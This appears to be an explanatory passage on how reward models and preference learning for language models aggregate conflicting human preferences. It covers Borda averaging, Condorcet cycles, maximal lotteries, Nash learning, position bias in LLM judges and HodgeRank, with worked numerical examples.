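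Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people disagree, this procedure ranks responses exactly by Borda score, given unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for each response. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. The rankings match because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, and a response with a higher reward has a higher predicted average.

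Suppose that 55% of people prefer response A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer C to A. The average win rates are 45% for A and 52.5% for both B and C, so the reward model puts B and C level and A below them. Its predictions are then wrong for every pair:

| Comparison | Actual share | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 45% |
| B over C | 60% | 50% |
| C over A | 65% | 55% |

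Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that ordinary preference learning performs the same Borda-style averaging whenever it lacks relevant context. The missing context could be who answered or the circumstances in which one person answered. If a traveller prefers fast flights for work and cheap ones for holidays, and the data do not record the purpose of each trip, the reward model averages the two preferences.

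The averages also depend on which responses are in the data. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of A that people like exactly as much as the original. C beats both versions 65% of the time, so its average rises to 56.7%, while B's falls to 50%. If the paraphrase is of C instead, B has the higher average, with 55% to C's 51.7%. This matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but the developer must decide how similar two responses must be to count as close.

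Real reward models calculate the rewards for all responses from shared parameters instead of fitting a separate reward for each one. This lets them score new responses but also introduces errors. When a reward model adds up weighted features, its fitted rewards can rank one response above another that everyone prefers. Such a model fails even Arrow's unanimity condition, which Borda scores satisfy.

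### When no reward score can fit

A different formula for fitting the rewards would not always help, because sometimes no score can represent a group's majority preferences. To represent them, a score must give the higher number to the majority's choice in every pair. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, such a score exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. In a cycle, each response would need a higher score than the next, and the last would need a higher score than the first, which is impossible. Without a cycle, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any scores that follow that ranking represent them.

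They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows. For example, if three people each rank three responses at random, their majority preferences form a cycle with probability 1/18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate trios, each with an independent 1/18 chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. With 300 responses, it is over 99%.

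The proof covers any fixed number of people, provided there are at least three. It also covers the Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others. Each response has a weight, and each person ranks the responses from the top down, picking each one from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows.

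These assumptions make cycles much more likely than they need to be in practice. Under the Luce model, a random person prefers a response with weight 2 to one with weight 1 two thirds of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so a reward score can represent the whole population's preferences perfectly. But the majority of a three-person panel will favour the less popular response 26% of the time, and these results can produce cycles. With a panel of 101, this would almost never happen. If the weights differ, the cycles in the theorem therefore come from asking a few people about many responses, and a larger panel would remove them.

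The limits on the weights matter too, because they rule out a response so bad that almost nobody would choose it and mean that a growing list must contain more and more responses of nearly equal popularity. Liu, Long and colleagues acknowledge that people usually rank only a few responses and that developers stop training before the model fully optimises the reward. One cycle among hundreds of responses also counts as a failure in their theorem, even if the score is right about almost every pair. They leave open how large the resulting errors are.

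Some cycles would remain no matter how many people were polled. If a third of a large population agreed with each of the three colleagues, cheap would beat middle, middle would beat fast, and fast would beat cheap, each by two thirds to one third. In a simulation by Liu, Long and colleagues, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produced a cycle. The theorem does not establish how often real populations divide in one of these ways, which is an empirical question.

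### Averages, distributions and lotteries

Borda-style averaging can override a majority even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. In an example from Liu, Long and colleagues, two people rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, and three people rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 3 beats each of the others by three votes to two, but response 1 has the better average rank and gets the highest reward. Nobody ranks response 1 last, whereas two people rank response 3 last, so this kind of result may be sensible for three colleagues sharing a flight. Critics usually object that such a rule favours bland answers over ones that some people love and others dislike.

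Developers sometimes take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the rewards, which discards the sizes of the majorities. The fitted rewards then rank responses by how many pairwise votes they win. In the five-person example, this would select response 3. In a three-way cycle, each response wins one pairwise vote, so all three tie.

Another remedy is to keep a distribution over utilities, so that disagreement stays visible. A developer can fit several reward models and assign each a share of the population. In the example with A, B and C, four groups of people with consistent preferences would reproduce all three percentages: 35% who rank them ABC, 25% BCA, 20% CAB and 20% CBA. An agent could then show a user several answers, ask which group they resemble, or pick a reward model at random and follow it.

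However, different distributions of preferences can produce the same pairwise percentages. A population of 15% ABC, 35% BCA, 30% CAB, 10% ACB and 10% BAC gives the same three figures as the first population, but 30% of people in it like C best and 45% like B best, compared with 40% and 25% in the first. The percentages also do not show how strongly people feel. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person can be enough to recover the distribution under mild conditions on how responses and preferences are structured, but one is not.

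Even an agent that knows the distribution perfectly needs a rule for trading one person's utility against another's before it can choose a flight for Ana, Ben and Chloe. Suppose one option gives everyone in a group a utility of 2, and another gives half the group 3 and the other half 1. Both options have the same average utility, but an agent that multiplies utilities would choose the first.

A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the alternatives, rather than naming a single winner, so that no alternative beats a random draw more than half the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes it as a target for language models. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A leads B by 10 percentage points, B leads C by 20 and C leads A by 30, the weights are 20 for A, 30 for B and 10 for C, which give probabilities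 of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

To check this, compare the lottery with always choosing A. The lottery draws A a third of the time, which counts as a tie, B half the time, which 45% of people prefer to A, and C a sixth of the time, which 65% prefer to A:

(1/3 × 50%) + (1/2 × 45%) + (1/6 × 65%) = 50%.

The result is also 50% against B and against C, and so against any mixture of the three. The three remedies treat the same percentages very differently:

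| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate (Borda) | 45% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Chance of being chosen by a random reward model, first population | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of being chosen by a random reward model, second population | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| Maximal lottery | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7% |

Maximal lotteries also have a theoretical advantage when people make errors. Halpern and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the logit rule, where higher precision means fewer errors. They bound the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. At high precision, the worst-case ratio for maximal lotteries is at most about half the precision, and no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a lower ratio. For fitted rewards, the worst-case ratio is at least about twice as high.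 These are worst cases, so they do not show which method does better on typical data.

### The case against a random choice

An agent that draws lots may answer the same request differently on different days, which makes it harder to predict and audit. It may also pick C even though 60% of people prefer B to C. A fixed choice would have the same problem, because whichever option is chosen from a cycle, a majority prefers another. Randomising seems easier to defend when a model answers a question of opinion for millions of people than when a single draw commits three colleagues to a 26-hour layover. The colleagues could at least agree to the draw beforehand.

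A lottery doesn't always protect minorities. If 51% of people prefer A to each alternative, A gets all the probability and the options the other 49% prefer get none. An option can also lose probability when it gains support. If C's share against A rises from 65% to 75%, the lottery's probabilities become 25% for A, 62.5% for B and 12.5% for C. C's probability falls because its stronger result against A helps B, the option that A beats. People who learned of this might reasonably object to the method, despite its guarantees.

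Exact copies of a response do not affect the lottery, apart from sharing that response's probability. Near-copies still can, however similar they are.

### Nash learning in practice

Nash learning from human feedback extends the lottery to language models. A preference model is trained to predict the chance that people prefer one response to another. Two language models then play a game in which each is scored by the predicted chance that people prefer its response to the other's. At the game's Nash equilibrium, neither model can raise its score by changing its behaviour. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which changes the equilibrium.

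*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites an early text-summarisation experiment in which a model trained this way won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with a reward score. Finding an equilibrium is harder than maximising a score, so practical versions use shortcuts.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, reimplemented one of these versions, Direct Nash Optimization. In their main experiments, each round had three steps:

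1. The model being trained wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o wrote a sixth.
2. GPT-4o scored all six, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by a large enough margin, usually two points.
3. Training made the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. It also reused some pairs from earlier rounds.

After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. But GPT-4o was the teacher, the opponent and the judge, and each result came from a single run. In a separate set of runs, leaving out GPT-4o's responses lowered the final win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, so part of the gain probably came from imitating a stronger model.

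The procedure also loses much of Nash learning's appeal. Scores for six responses to one prompt always form a ranking, with or without ties, so the training pairs for that prompt cannot contain a cycle. The theoretical guarantee applies to a mixture of the models from every round, but the practical version keeps only one, and Tsai and colleagues note that it does not inherit the guarantees. Their results show that the method can produce better-liked responses, but they did not test whether it preserves a mixture of answers when people's preferences form a cycle.

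### Averaging one model's answers

When conflicting preferences come from a single source, the agent can ask that source again. Developers often use language models to compare two texts, and *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. An agent can reduce this effect by asking in both orders and averaging the answers.

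The method of averaging affects the result. Suppose a model's preference for A adds 1 to the exponent in the logit rule, and a bias towards the first position adds 3 when A comes first and subtracts 3 when it comes second. The model picks A 98% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. The average is 55%, but an unbiased model with the same preference would pick A 73% of the time. Averaging the probabilities identifies the preferred option but understates the strength of the preference. Averaging the exponents, 4 and −2, recovers the correct value of 1.

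The direction of the bias varies between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary in 87% of the 908 cases where order affected its verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases, favouring the second summary in 48% of them and the first in 27%. Averaging over a few versions of a question may remove most of the effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when models chose a score from a list, averaging over about three random orders of the list gave most of the achievable improvement in agreement with human ratings.

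Repeated sampling deals with random variation in the same way. If a model picks the better option 80% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will favor that option 94% of the time. The chance of a cycle among three options then falls from 16% to about 5%. But if the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, taking more answers per pair makes the cycle more likely to appear. A cycle that persists under repetition is therefore evidence of a real conflict.

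Asking several models does not remove errors they share, and *CARE* (2026) warns that biases can compound when developers pool many models' judgements.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

An average gives a ranking but does not show how much contradiction went into it. HodgeRank, a method from 2011, measures both. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes it as a least-squares fit. Let Y(x, y) be the lead of x over y, which is the share of answers favouring x minus the share favouring y. HodgeRank chooses scores s to minimise

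Σ w(x, y) × [s(x) − s(y) − Y(x, y)]²,

where the sum runs over pairs and the weight w is usually the number of comparisons.

Now suppose that the percentages for A, B and C came from one model answering each question many times. With equal weights, each score is the option's average lead, counting zero against itself. The scores are −0.067 for A and 0.033 for both B and C. The fit divides each lead into two parts:

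| Comparison | Observed lead | Explained by the scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| B over C | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| C over A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The remainder is a pure cycle, with the same lead at every step. The squares of the observed leads add up to 0.14, of which the scores account for 0.02 and the cycle for 0.12. The ranking therefore explains only 14% of the pattern, and an agent that reported "B and C tie, A is last" would omit most of it. With more options and some missing comparisons, the remainder can also contain longer loops that do not break down into three-way cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) similarly uses separate terms for the ranking and cyclic parts of human preferences when training language models.

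Sampling error also leaves a remainder, so a small remainder is not evidence of conflict. An agent can compare the remainder with the one left by a simulated consistent model, as Ford and colleagues did with errors in price judgements.

### When an average hides a conflict

A ranking can look reliable because it is stable, even if the answers behind it are contradictory. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested this by having three small open models compare people in need of housing or emergency care, two at a time. They collected 40% of the possible comparisons, combined them into a ranking, and repeated the process with a fresh sample. As the number of people grew from dozens to hundreds, the two rankings agreed more closely, but the share of triples that formed a cycle stayed about the same.

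Qwen 2.5 7B produced the most stable rankings on all four datasets, but it had the most cycles on three of them. Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four. More comparisons average out the contradictions without resolving them, so a person's place in the housing queue may depend partly on how the method happens to break cycles. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend checking both stability and cycles. If there are few cycles but the rankings are unstable, collecting more comparisons should help.

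Conflict can also arise when an agent pools answers to different questions. A system that is better at coding may be worse at writing, so rankings can differ from one question to another. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) used scores that ten language models had given to 63 AI systems. Each test took one model's scores for seven similar systems on five questions, counting each question as one vote. The scores on any one question can always be put in order, but the majority preferences across the five questions formed a cycle in 34.7% of the 3,600 tests.

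Most of these cycles seem to have been weak. Liu, Chen and Yan smoothed the data by describing each system with two numbers instead of one, which still allows cycles. Only 103 of the 1,249 cyclic tests stayed cyclic. With only five questions, narrow majorities can arise by chance, though smoothing could also have removed some small but genuine cycles.

They then used the two numbers to find a single order. Where the original data had cycles, this order fell short of the best-fitting order by 44% less than Borda averaging did. Where there were no cycles, counting pairwise wins did better than their method. The test measured how well each order fitted the same five questions, so it doesn't show which would better predict a sixth.

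Whether an agent should average conflicting answers depends on what made them differ. It can safely average over the order of the options and the random seed, because neither should matter to the user. It should be more careful with differences that could matter, such as the purpose of a trip. Suppose a traveller's past answers are evenly split between the fast flight and the cheap one. Averaging them would make the traveller look indifferent. But if all the answers favouring the fast flight concerned business trips, and none of the others did, the agent only needs to ask what this trip is for.
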